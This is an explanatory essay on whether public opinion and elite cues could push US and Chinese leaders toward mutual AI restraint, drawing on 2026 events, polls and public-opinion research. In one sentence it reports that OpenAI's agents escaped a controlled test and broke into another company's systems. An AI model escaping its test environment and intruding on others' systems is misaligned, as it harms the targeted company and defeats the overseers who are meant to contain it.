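# Elite cues and whether public opinion could constrain leaders on AI restraint

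## What would it mean for the public to restrain leaders on AI?

Mutual restraint on artificial intelligence (AI) means that two or more rival states each limit their development or use of advanced AI on the understanding that the others do the same. Similarly, two shops on the same street can both close on Sundays without losing much business, though either would lose customers by closing alone. The states that matter most for advanced AI are the United States and China.

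One claim is that ordinary people could push these two governments towards such an arrangement. Many people are uneasy about AI (64% of Americans think it is developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*), and leaders who ignore this unease risk losing support. Leaders therefore have a reason to seek limits and, since no government wants to hold back alone, to seek them jointly with the rival. The opposing claim is that leaders shape public opinion. Few people have studied AI or Chinese policy, so they adopt the views of leaders they trust, and if those leaders describe AI as a race, the public will want to win it. Present worry would then be a weak basis for policy, because a determined president could talk the public out of much of it.

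Such a leader sends an elite cue, which is a signal from a politician, official, expert or other prominent figure that people use to form an opinion without studying the issue. A cue can convey rivalry framing, which presents AI chiefly as a contest with another country that must be won. This framing can crowd out the question of whether building AI benefits anyone. President Donald Trump made this kind of argument in a television interview in November 2026, which the Financial Express reported in *'China has no guardrails'*: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it."

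Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they judge leaders or vote. Residents may sincerely tell a pollster that the town library should stay open later, but choose their councillor based on rents. Concern about AI can also have low salience. The Los Angeles Times quoted Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who expects driverless trucks to threaten his job, as saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A worry like his may be strong without changing how anyone votes.

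### Five conditions

For mass concern to bring about mutual restraint, each of the following has to hold, at least roughly.

1. People hold a steady view. If a majority for slower AI comes and goes with the week's news or the wording of the question, a leader has little to respond to and can wait.
2. The view does not simply copy leaders' words. If it does, a leader who dislikes it can change it instead of obeying it.
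3. The view survives the argument about the rival. Someone may favour slowing down in general and drop the idea on hearing that China will carry on.
4. Leaders expect to pay for ignoring the view, and do respond. This depends on salience, and on whether voters can tell which politician to blame.
5. Some comparable pressure exists in the rival state. Without it, the most that American opinion can produce by itself is American restraint.

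The second condition is hard to check. If a president calls AI safe and most people remain worried, they may have made up their own minds, or they may be following other elites. Company heads and scientists also send elite cues, and in 2026 several of the best known were telling the public to worry.

The fifth condition follows from the structure of the contest. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) applied game theory to American AI companies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. Framing AI as a rivalry between states puts them in the same position. In an invented example, a government scores 3 if it races while its rival slows, 2 if both slow, 0 if both race, and −2 if it slows while its rival races. Racing scores higher whatever the rival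 does, so both governments race and end with 0 instead of 2. Now suppose voters punish racing, and the leader counts that punishment as a loss of 1.5.

| The government's choice | Score if the rival slows | Score if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | −2 |
| Race, with no cost at home | 3 | 0 |
| Race, with a cost at home of 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The leader under pressure now prefers to slow if the rival slows (2 against 1.5), but still prefers to race if the rival races (−1.5 against −2). If both leaders face this cost, mutual restraint becomes possible but not certain, because each still wants assurance that the other will slow. Talks and inspection are meant to provide that assurance. If only one leader faces the cost, the other keeps racing, so the first does too, and voters have made their leader worse off without changing what he does. At a cost above 2, he would slow down even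 if the rival kept racing.

However, the other government may have a reason for restraint that doesn't come from voters, such as fear of losing control of the technology. When Trump met President Xi Jinping in November, Xi said that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If Chinese leaders mean this, and would accept limits to secure it, mutual restraint would still be possible even if the fifth condition failed. China's restraint would then depend on its leaders' own fears, and public pressure would explain at most the American side.

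### Forcing, ruling out and permitting

Public opinion can force a policy, rule one out, or merely permit one. It forces a policy when a leader adopts something he would otherwise have refused, because refusing has become too politically risky. For example, a president might sign a treaty limiting AI against his own judgement because he fears losing the next election. Opinion rules a policy out when the leader can still choose among several courses but one has become too risky to try. A government might shelve a plan to let AI systems launch strikes without a human order, for instance, because it expects an outcry. Opinion merely permits a policy when most people would accept it or hardly notice, so the leader can safely adopt it or do nothing.

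Forcing a treaty would demand much more of the public than permitting one. American opinion could force a treaty only if it met the first four conditions in full and kept meeting them through months of negotiation, but it would permit one as long as there was no large and angry opposition. Evidence that the public would permit a treaty will therefore nearly always look stronger than evidence that it could force one. A poll in which most people favour an agreement with China may show only that a president who wanted one could have it.

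Public opinion can also rule out restraint, for example if voters would not forgive a president who slowed AI development and let China take the lead. Or an uneasy public might accept either racing or restraint, which would leave the decision to leaders even though no one had persuaded the public to worry less.

### What Americans heard in 2026

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the time of the first reports, and Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, reported 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international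 effort to develop them. They were particularly concerned about automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones.

The letter asked for less than much of the public may have supposed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories had not asked for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer thezvi, who endorsed the letter, also read it as a call to prepare for future coordination without changing the present pace. Axios, by contrast, presented it as part of the momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism", and reported in the same article that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the "need" to slow down. Someone who saw only the headlines could easily have received a stronger cue than the signatories sent.

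The company heads then went further. On September 12, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI (September 2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also expressed support. A single company could carry out only the first proposal on its own, and slowing down still depended on rivals at home and abroad.

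Trump, by contrast, dismissed the idea of AI taking over. "The whole thing is a hoax," he said that month in a call to Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. He added, in remarks that the Financial Express quoted, that people who criticised AI were playing into the hands of those who did not want it to happen, and "that could also be China". This goes beyond the claim that America must stay ahead, because it gives listeners a reason to distrust anyone who asks for caution, including the company heads. After Xi's visit to Washington later in September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

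His administration had nevertheless imposed some limits. Fortune reported that Anthropic had earlier suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities to be similar to those of Anthropic's models. The US government placed these limits on its own companies without a corresponding step by China, and they fit poorly with what the president said. A citizen taking cues from his words would have learned little about them.

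The White House accord of September 29 blurred the message further. Trump and six executives, including Amodei, Musk and Huang, signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using the term Trump had ordered officials to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them all. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) notes that it is voluntary, with no penalties and no rule on who picks the auditors. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called Trump unserious about the risks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei had asked the country to slow down, and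 within three weeks he signed a pact with a president who refused to. Viewers could take the ceremony as a sign either that the danger was real or that it was under control.

The first formal step with China came between the essay and the accord. On September 25 the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", along with a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents, according to the terms quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither government agreed to limit anything, so this was not yet mutual restraint. Public opinion permitted the dialogue, but there is little sign that it forced the governments to agree to it. The dialogue does not look like a concession to worried voters, since Trump was repeatedly dismissing fears that AI could threaten humanity,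 as CNA reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

Trump's tone shifted in November, after Democrats won the midterm elections. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", but rejected any rules that would leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). The fourth condition would lead us to expect a president to soften after an electoral defeat. But Trump named no particular safeguard, and within two weeks, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

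Meanwhile, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more practical kind of cooperation. In a November 10 speech, he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, though they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

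This agreement comes closer to mutual restraint than anything else the two governments announced that autumn, because each would limit a use of AI on the understanding that the other would too. But it is narrow. It covers military use, not development, AsiaOne mentioned no way to check compliance, and the words Xinhua attributed to Xi are more general than Bessent's. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies still had to keep their lead. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips days earlier. A fourth meeting between the two presidents was due in Miami in mid-December.

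The Shenzhen understanding fits what Americans say they want, since about eight in ten consider it highly important that the government keep AI under human control. But a leader can do what the public wants for his own reasons, and one who believes he is winning a race gives up little by promising to keep a human in command.

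## Can the public hold a steady view on foreign policy?

For about twenty years after the Second World War, most American scholars of public opinion thought that the answer was no. Later writers named this view the Almond–Lippmann consensus, after the political scientist Gabriel Almond and the journalist Walter Lippmann. Holsti (1992), in *Public Opinion and Foreign Policy*, divided it into three propositions:

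- **Volatility.** Opinion swings so much that no government can build a sound foreign policy on it.
- **Incoherence.** People's answers about foreign affairs have so little structure that they hardly count as opinions.
- **Irrelevance.** Public opinion has very little effect on what governments do abroad.

Polls can show whether public opinion is volatile or incoherent, and either would undermine the first condition for mutual restraint, that people hold a steady view. Whether public opinion is irrelevant depends on how governments behave, so polls alone cannot settle it.

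### The case against the public

In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925), Lippmann argued that ordinary people are too busy earning a living to study public affairs. He thought the problem was worst in foreign policy, where people have almost no direct experience and rely on "pictures in the head" that may differ greatly from the real world. He also doubted that newspapers could correct these pictures, and his own study of the New York Times's coverage of the Russian revolution did not ease that doubt.

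By the time of *The Public Philosophy* (1955), Lippmann considered the public dangerous as well as ignorant. He wrote that prevailing opinion had been "destructively wrong at the critical junctures", too pacifist in peacetime and too warlike in war, and had forced governments to act against their better judgement. He wanted presidents to have more freedom to act. The idea that public opinion was irrelevant, which Lippmann clearly did not hold in 1955, joined the consensus in the 1960s, when researchers looked for the public's influence and found little.

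Almond set out the idea of "mood" in *The American People and Foreign Policy* (1950). He argued that most Americans were normally indifferent to the rest of the world. A crisis could make them apprehensive or angry, but this mood would fade. According to Caspary (1970) in *The "Mood Theory"*, Almond therefore predicted that even a temporary Russian retreat might set off strong demands for the United States to demobilise. He later told an audience at the National War College that the public was often "apathetic when it should be concerned, and panicky when it should be calm".

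The most damaging data came from a 1964 study by Philip Converse, also a political scientist. He asked whether a person's answer on one issue helped to predict the same person's answer on another. It often did among candidates for Congress, but it helped very little among the general public. He also found that people's answers in 1956 were a poor guide to their answers to the same questions in 1958, and a worse one by 1960. Converse concluded that many people had "non-attitudes", answers they give only because an interviewer has asked. Someone who has never thought about whether the United States should share AI testing methods with China may pick "yes" when a pollster calls and "no" a year later without having changed their mind.

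### What repeated questions showed

The Vietnam War led scholars to re-examine the evidence. Many of them had wanted a strong president who could ignore the public, and they had now seen a president do so. Lippmann himself came to think the public understood the war better than the Johnson administration did.

Caspary challenged the data behind mood theory. Almond had relied heavily on a single survey question, which asked people to name the most important issue of the day. Answers to that question measure attention, which jumps whenever a crisis begins or ends. A person can stop naming Russia as the main problem and still support the alliance against it. Caspary examined a wider set of questions and, according to Holsti, found what he called a "strong and stable permissive mood" towards American involvement abroad. A permissive mood, though, allows a government to act without forcing it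 to.

The largest test came from the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, who collected policy questions that pollsters had asked Americans in identical words at different times since 1935. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) reports on 1,128 such questions. On 58% of them, the public's answers never moved by as much as 6 percentage points, the minimum the researchers counted as a real change. Of the 556 changes that met this threshold, 44% were under 10 points and only 13% were 20 points or more.

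Mood theory, however, predicts that opinion will not only change but also swing back. Page and Shapiro therefore counted fluctuations, defined as at least two significant changes in opposite directions within two years, or at least three within four years. Only 31 of the 173 questions with enough readings (18%) showed any. Their later book, *The Rational Public* (1992), extended the record to 1990 and defended the same conclusion.

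Barabas, in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, objected to the 6-point threshold because it ignored how many people each poll had interviewed. If two polls each question 1,000 people and opinion is near 50%, a gap of about 4.4 points is already unlikely to be due to chance, so Page and Shapiro would have counted a real 5-point change as no change. Their 58% figure therefore probably makes the public look somewhat more stable than it was. A stricter count might also find more small reversals, but it would be unlikely to find the large, sudden swings that Almond feared.

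The changes also tended to make sense. Page and Shapiro traced nearly all of them to major events, slow social change or new information in the media. In recessions, for example, fewer Americans wanted to spend money on the space programme. John Mueller found in 1973 that opposition to the Korean and Vietnam wars grew along with the number of American battle deaths. Bruce Jentleson, who described a "pretty prudent public" in 1992, found that Americans after Vietnam were much readier to support force to restrain another state's conduct abroad than to change its internal politics. Someone who backs one intervention and opposes the next may therefore be applying the same rule both times.

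That also answers part of the charge of incoherence. Converse had looked for links between views on specific issues, whereas Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley (1987) looked for a hierarchy. In their model, a few core values, such as a belief about whether war is moral, shape broad postures, such as militarism or isolationism, and these postures shape views on particular policies. Their survey respondents did organise their views in this way. A person with a generally tough-minded outlook could give fairly consistent answers about defence spending, nuclear weapons and Soviet policy without knowing much about any of them. Similarly, someone who distrusts any powerful machine that people cannot switch off could hold consistent views on military AI and the release of new models without knowing how the technology works.

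This research found that people who knew few facts could use simple rules to reach fairly stable positions. Holsti notes that none of it found the public to be well informed. Several studies that re-interviewed the same people and corrected for measurement error also concluded that individuals' foreign-policy attitudes were about as stable as their domestic ones. One of these studies covered the late 1980s, when relations with the Soviet Union were changing fast.

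### How unsteady people can produce a steady total

Even so, Converse and Page and Shapiro could all have been right about their own data, because a total can stay still while the people in it move. Suppose that a pollster asks 1,000 people whether AI development should slow down, and asks the same people again a month later. Six hundred lean towards yes and 400 towards no, but weakly. On any given day, each has a one-in-five chance of answering against their own leaning, perhaps because they misheard the question or had just read something unusual. On average, the answers would come out like this:

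| Answers in the two polls | People who lean yes | People who lean no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes both times | 384 | 16 | 400 |
| Yes, then no | 96 | 64 | 160 |
| No, then yes | 96 | 64 | 160 |
| No both times | 24 | 256 | 280 |

Both polls show 56% for slowing down, although 320 people, almost a third of the sample, changed their answer. The changes cancel out because 160 people moved in each direction. Druckman and Leeper (2011), in *Is Public Opinion Stable?*, use this mechanism to explain part of the gap between studies of individuals and studies of totals. The errors cancel out only in the change between the two polls, and they still lower measured support in each poll from the true 60% to 56%.

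Page and Shapiro argued that the steady totals do not come from people with no leaning answering at random. They reasoned that if everyone mentally tossed a coin, every question would split evenly, whereas the real answers range from even splits to lopsided majorities and fall into patterns across related questions.

Errors cancel out only if one person's error is unrelated to another's. Suppose that between the two polls everyone in the sample hears the same speech calling warnings about AI a hoax. A quarter of those who would have said yes now say no, and nobody moves the other way. The second poll will then show 42% instead of 56%. Interviewing a million people would not correct this, because the speech has pushed all the errors in one direction. If people heard the speech before every poll, the figure would stay at 42% and look like a settled public judgement, even though the repeated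 speech was keeping it steady.

Page and Shapiro themselves suspected that American news had a lasting slant towards nationalism and the policies of whichever party was in power. They conceded that their totals could not show how many citizens had weighed costs and benefits and how many had taken cues from experts and other opinion leaders. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) found that participants clung to the opinion they had formed when they first saw an issue presented, and suggested that opinions often stay stable because people seek out information in a biased way. A stable opinion can therefore come from the way a leader first presented an issue.

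### AI questions asked more than once

Polls on AI use many wordings, and a difference in results caused by wording can easily look like a change in opinion. Only asking the same question repeatedly can show whether opinion is volatile, and few AI questions have been repeated so far.

The best-known result comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed on October 5, 2026. According to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025. In the October poll, 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Majorities in both parties wanted stricter regulation.

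The apparent rise from 58% in August 2025 to 62% may come entirely from counting different people. The 62% is a share of voters, but Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) describes the August poll as a survey of 4,446 adults, not only voters. A blog, Mr. Branding (2025), gives 58% as the share of all Americans who then saw AI as a possible threat to humankind. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023 found that 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Its question was similar, but nothing shows that it was the same.

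The flat line between August 2025 and October 2026 is meaningful because a good deal happened in between. OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into another company's systems, the heads of AI companies called for a slower pace, and the president called the danger a hoax. People noticed at least some of this. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown.

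Druckman and Leeper expect opinion to move when people with weak attitudes hear a persuasive message, and to stay stable when attitudes are strong or there is no such message. By that reasoning, the steady 62% is evidence that many voters had already made up their minds. The evidence is modest, because the messages opposed each other and Amodei may have persuaded about as many people as Trump did, leaving the total unchanged.

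Opinion about everyday harms moved a lot more. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats several questions from the university's poll of April 2025:

| Share of US adults who said that | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% | +11 |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% | +10 |
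| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% | +14 |
| AI may make their own job obsolete, and this concerns them (employed adults only) | 21% | 30% | +9 |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% | +5 |

The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, or 4.3 for employed adults. Most of these changes are too large to be chance, though the 5-point change on regulation is borderline and would have counted as no change under Page and Shapiro's rule. Changes of 10 to 14 points in eleven months are large by the standards of their record. But answers to every question in the table moved towards worry. The answers on daily life also suggest that many people were forming an opinion rather than reversing one. The share with no view fell by 7 points, from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good than harm fell by only 4. Trust in AI-generated information hardly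 changed, even as many more people used AI for research.

Other repeated questions show a less consistent pattern. Gallup (2026), in a survey series with Bentley University, found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Mood theory would predict this reversal, but it may also be a reasonable response to a year of alarming news. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), by contrast, found trends similar to those in its 2022 report, with Americans still seeing both risks and benefits. It also notes that AI is not a polarised issue. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March. With about 1,300 people in each poll, the three-point rise could easily be chance.

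American opinion on AI does not look volatile so far. The fear of losing control held steady, and everyday worries rose without falling back. But this evidence is limited because most of the questions have only two readings. Detecting a fluctuation in Page and Shapiro's sense takes at least three, so the Quinnipiac data and the Reuters figures on humankind could not have shown one even if it had occurred.

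Incoherence is harder to judge. In both years of Quinnipiac polling, far more people expected AI to cut jobs in general than worried about their own, by 35 points in 2025 and 40 in 2026. These beliefs are compatible, since a worker can expect fewer jobs overall and still feel safe in their own, and people answering at random would be unlikely to produce such a gap twice. But Converse's test requires the same individuals' answers across several issues and years. These polls compare only totals, so they cannot show whether a person who feared for humankind in 2025 still did in 2026.

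### What a steady percentage leaves out

Someone answering the Reuters question could agree that AI "could" get out of control whether they thought disaster was likely or put the chance at 2%. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of Americans in October 2026, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% a high risk that many jobs would disappear, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The two polls covered different groups and outcomes, so their figures do not conflict. But a politician would be badly mistaken to read the 62% as the share of voters who expect catastrophe.

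Some of the answers probably have little thought behind them. In the Quinnipiac University poll of March 2026, 53% of adults said that they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI. When asked whether the people leading AI development represented their interests, 46% chose the option that they did not know enough to say. Far fewer declined to answer the questions that lacked this option, which suggests that some of the answers to those questions were improvised. But ignorance does not explain the worry, because a majority at every level of self-rated knowledge expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, from 54% of those who said they knew a great deal to 61% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

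Asking people about a danger also doesn't show what they would give up to avoid it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI development altogether.

Voters can be concerned about AI without making it a priority. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said so of foreign competition (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). But voters judged each threat separately and never had to choose between them, so these figures do not show which mattered most to them. The question Almond relied on, about the most important issue of the day, comes closer to measuring salience, and Caspary objected that Almond had mistaken it for a measure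 of opinion. With AI, it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a measure of opinion as a measure of salience. Concern could hold at 62% for years while attention rose and fell with each new incident. A president who disliked limits on AI could then wait until voters were thinking about something else, without having to persuade anyone that AI was safe.

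## How much do people take their foreign-policy views from leaders?

Voters may have formed their fears about AI themselves or picked them up from people they trust, and steady poll results cannot show which. Whether the second condition for mutual restraint is met depends on the answer.

Most research on the question starts from a model by the political scientist John Zaller. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he argued that people rarely have a fixed attitude on a specific issue. They form an answer when asked, using whatever ideas come to mind, and political elites largely set the terms in which the news media discuss those ideas.

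### Receive, accept, sample

In Zaller's model, a message changes a person's view only if they receive it, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then accept it rather than resist it. The chance of this is the chance that they receive the message multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received.

People who follow the news are more likely to receive a political message but can be less likely to accept it, because they are better at noticing when it clashes with their own politics. According to the teaching summary *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist a message only when they know enough to see the clash. Someone who doesn't know what each party supports has little reason to be suspicious of a message.

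Suppose that politicians start arguing about a pact under which the United States and China would inspect each other's largest data centres, and that nobody has a view on it yet. These are invented figures for people who support one of the two parties:

| | Inattentive | Moderately attentive | Very attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of receiving a message | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of accepting it from their own party's leaders | 80% | 80% | 80% |
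| Chance of accepting it from the other party's leaders | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| **Share their own leaders persuade** | 8% | 40% | 72% |
| **Share the other party's leaders persuade** | 7% | 20% | 9% |

Leaders of the other party persuade moderately attentive people most often. Half of this group hears their message and 40% of those who hear it agree, so 20% of the group is persuaded. Inattentive people would be easier to convince but seldom hear the message, while very attentive people nearly always hear it and nearly always reject it.

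The third step, sampling, happens when a pollster calls. Zaller used "consideration" for any idea that gives a person a reason to lean one way or the other, and most people hold some on both sides. He claimed, as quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, that people answer by averaging the considerations most accessible at that moment. A factory worker might believe both that AI threatens her job and that China must not get ahead. She may favour a slowdown in a week of layoffs and oppose it after a report on Chinese missiles.

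Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a reassessment of his book, showed how much people's answers to the same question can change. Interviewers asked the same Americans in 1990 and 1992 to place themselves on a seven-point scale from fewer to more government services. 22% chose the same point both times, 17% gave answers that pointed in different directions, and 21% had an opinion in one year but not the other. Converse had attributed this kind of instability to non-attitudes. Zaller attributed much of it to ambivalence, meaning that people have real ideas that conflict. A leader can therefore move an ambivalent voter by reminding her of ideas she already holds that support his position.

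### When leaders agree and when they split

Two patterns follow from the model. Zaller named them in a chapter called *The mainstream and polarization effects*.

The mainstream effect occurs when leaders of both parties back the same policy. Zaller's opening example was President Nixon's surprise decision in 1971 to control wages and prices. The decision reversed his own policy, and commentators across the political spectrum praised it at once. In the invented example, if both parties' leaders endorse the data-centre pact, every partisan can hear the case for it from their own side. Support then rises with attention among Democrats and Republicans alike, from 8% among the least attentive to 40% in the middle group and 72% among the most attentive.

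The polarization effect occurs when leaders divide, and it pushes the people who know most about politics furthest apart. If Democratic leaders back the pact and Republican leaders attack it equally loudly, 72% of very attentive Democrats accept the case for it and 9% accept the case against. For very attentive Republicans, the figures are reversed. The margin in favor of their own leaders' message is therefore 63 points in each party, compared with 20 points among moderately attentive people and one point among the inattentive.

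Survey data often show that well-informed citizens divide more along party lines than other people do, which may surprise anyone who expects them to think for themselves. In a 2008 survey of registered voters, Zaller found that the gaps between Democrats and Republicans on taxes, Iraq, abortion, guns and several other issues were wider among the best informed. He also reported that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the budget deficit a very important problem when George W. Bush ran one, while Republicans were more likely to do so when Barack Obama ran one. Both times, the gap was largest among well-informed people.

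Differences like these could arise without cues if informed people with different values reason to opposite conclusions. The Vietnam War provides a better test. Between 1964 and 1966, the pro-war message was strong and a weaker antiwar message was just emerging. If liberals had been working out their own objections, moderately informed liberals should also have turned against the war, only more slowly than highly informed ones. Instead, they became more supportive while highly informed liberals turned against it. The model can explain this, because only the most attentive liberals would have picked up the weaker antiwar message. This explanation requires a version of the model with two opposing messages, which Zaller (1991) had developed in *Information, Values, and Opinion*.

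Some researchers doubt that attention matters so much. Paul Goren found in 2004 that, after correcting for measurement error, poorly informed people linked their political values to policies about as well as informed people. Zaller replied that the correction removes too much because it treats genuine ambivalence as a fault in the survey question. Neither side can directly observe why an answer changed. But the dispute is about who responds to messages and how strongly, and the Vietnam pattern still needs an explanation even if Goren is right.

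### Do people judge a war or follow their party?

War is the hardest case for the idea that people take their views from leaders, because leaders cannot hide the deaths it causes. Mueller's work on Korea and Vietnam suggested that people do respond to those deaths. Berinsky (2007), in *Assuming the costs of war*, examined surveys from the Second World War and the Iraq War and found little evidence that people weighed costs against benefits in any complex way. Their support for the wars instead followed the pattern of agreement and conflict among politicians.

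His 2009 book, *In Time of War*, added an experiment on a hypothetical American intervention in South Korea. Reading about the parties' positions affected people's support for it, while reading about casualties had no statistically significant effect. Democrats became less supportive when they read that Republicans backed the intervention, but did not become more supportive when they read that Democrats backed it. The experiment took place in June 2006, when the Iraq War was going badly and the parties were already far apart on using force. Berinsky accepted that events sometimes matter a great deal and that attacks such as Pearl Harbor and September 11 affected support for war. But he argued that support mostly followed the "ebb and flow of partisan and group-based political conflict", as quoted by MIT Political Science.

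Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler (2005), in *Success Matters*, reanalysed published polls on Iraq and ran a series of their own, asking how many American deaths people would tolerate. Tolerance depended on whether people thought the war was right and, above all, on whether they expected it to succeed. Gelpi and colleagues later found that expected success best predicted tolerance of casualties, while people's views on whether the war had been right best predicted how they voted in 2004. On this account, the public reasons sensibly about casualties, and few people will accept them in a war they think is already lost.

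Berinsky and Gelpi's team agree that casualties alone did not drive opinion. They disagree about what did, but both may be partly right, because voters cannot see a war for themselves and their expectations of success often depend on what a president or a general says about how it is going. Berinsky found that Democrats and Republicans disagreed even about how many American soldiers had died in Iraq. The public could therefore reason sensibly, but from information that leaders supplied. Leaders probably have most control over this information at the start of a war, before reporters and returning soldiers can contradict them.

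### The same message from different messengers

Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, suspected that researchers disagreed about cues partly because each had studied a single issue. They ran nine experiments of the same design in one 2012 survey of about 2,000 Americans. On each issue, a control group read only a short description of the policy. Three other groups also read the same view, one that many experts held, but the researchers credited it to experts with no stated party for one group, to Democrats for another and to Republicans for the third.

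This table shows how much the share of people who agreed with the experts changed, in percentage points, on three of the nine issues. "Cap and trade" limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell emission permits.

| Experts' view | Who read it | Experts with no stated party | Democratic experts | Republican experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not retaliate over China's currency policy | Democrats | +23 | +16 | +12 |
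| | Republicans | +16 | +18 | +20 |
| Shift US naval forces towards China | Democrats | +7 | +9 | no clear change |
| | Republicans | +9 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Adopt cap and trade | Democrats | no clear change | no clear change | −11 |
| | Republicans | no clear change | no clear change | +11 |

On China's currency, Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction whoever was speaking. Only 13% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans in the control group had agreed with the experts, so there was plenty of room for persuasion and little partisan division to impede it. On cap and trade, the parties stood about 40 points apart, and nonpartisan experts did not change opinion. A Republican endorsement won over some Republicans but drove away as many Democrats, even though Democrats were the policy's natural supporters. The naval question fell in between, though two of its three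 shifts, both produced by nonpartisan experts, are only weakly distinguishable from chance.

Americans therefore held some views on China less firmly than others, at least in 2012. Many had no firm position on a technical economic dispute and would listen to almost any expert. The survey measured opinions only moments after people read the message, and the results do not show what happens when a president argues with those experts on television for a year.

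The experts' message changed opinion less on Syria than on China's currency. It should have worked about as well, because over 80% of people did not share the experts' support for intervention and the parties hardly differed. Its effects were small in 2012 and close to zero in August 2013, when the researchers repeated the question after a chemical attack had put Syria at the top of the news. They found that weariness after Iraq and Afghanistan helped to explain why people resisted the message.

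In experiments on oil drilling and immigration, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, found that party endorsements influenced people more when they heard that the parties were far apart. People also became more confident in their opinions, even though they relied less on the substance of the arguments.

Partisans may go along with a leader simply because he says what they already believe. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Barber and Pope separated loyalty from belief by using issues on which Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements. They told some people about his liberal statement and others about his conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. The effect was strongest among people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, Trump supporters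 and, surprisingly, self-described conservatives. A follow-up article, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, notes that the 2019 study also found a weaker effect among Democrats who heard a cue from Obama.

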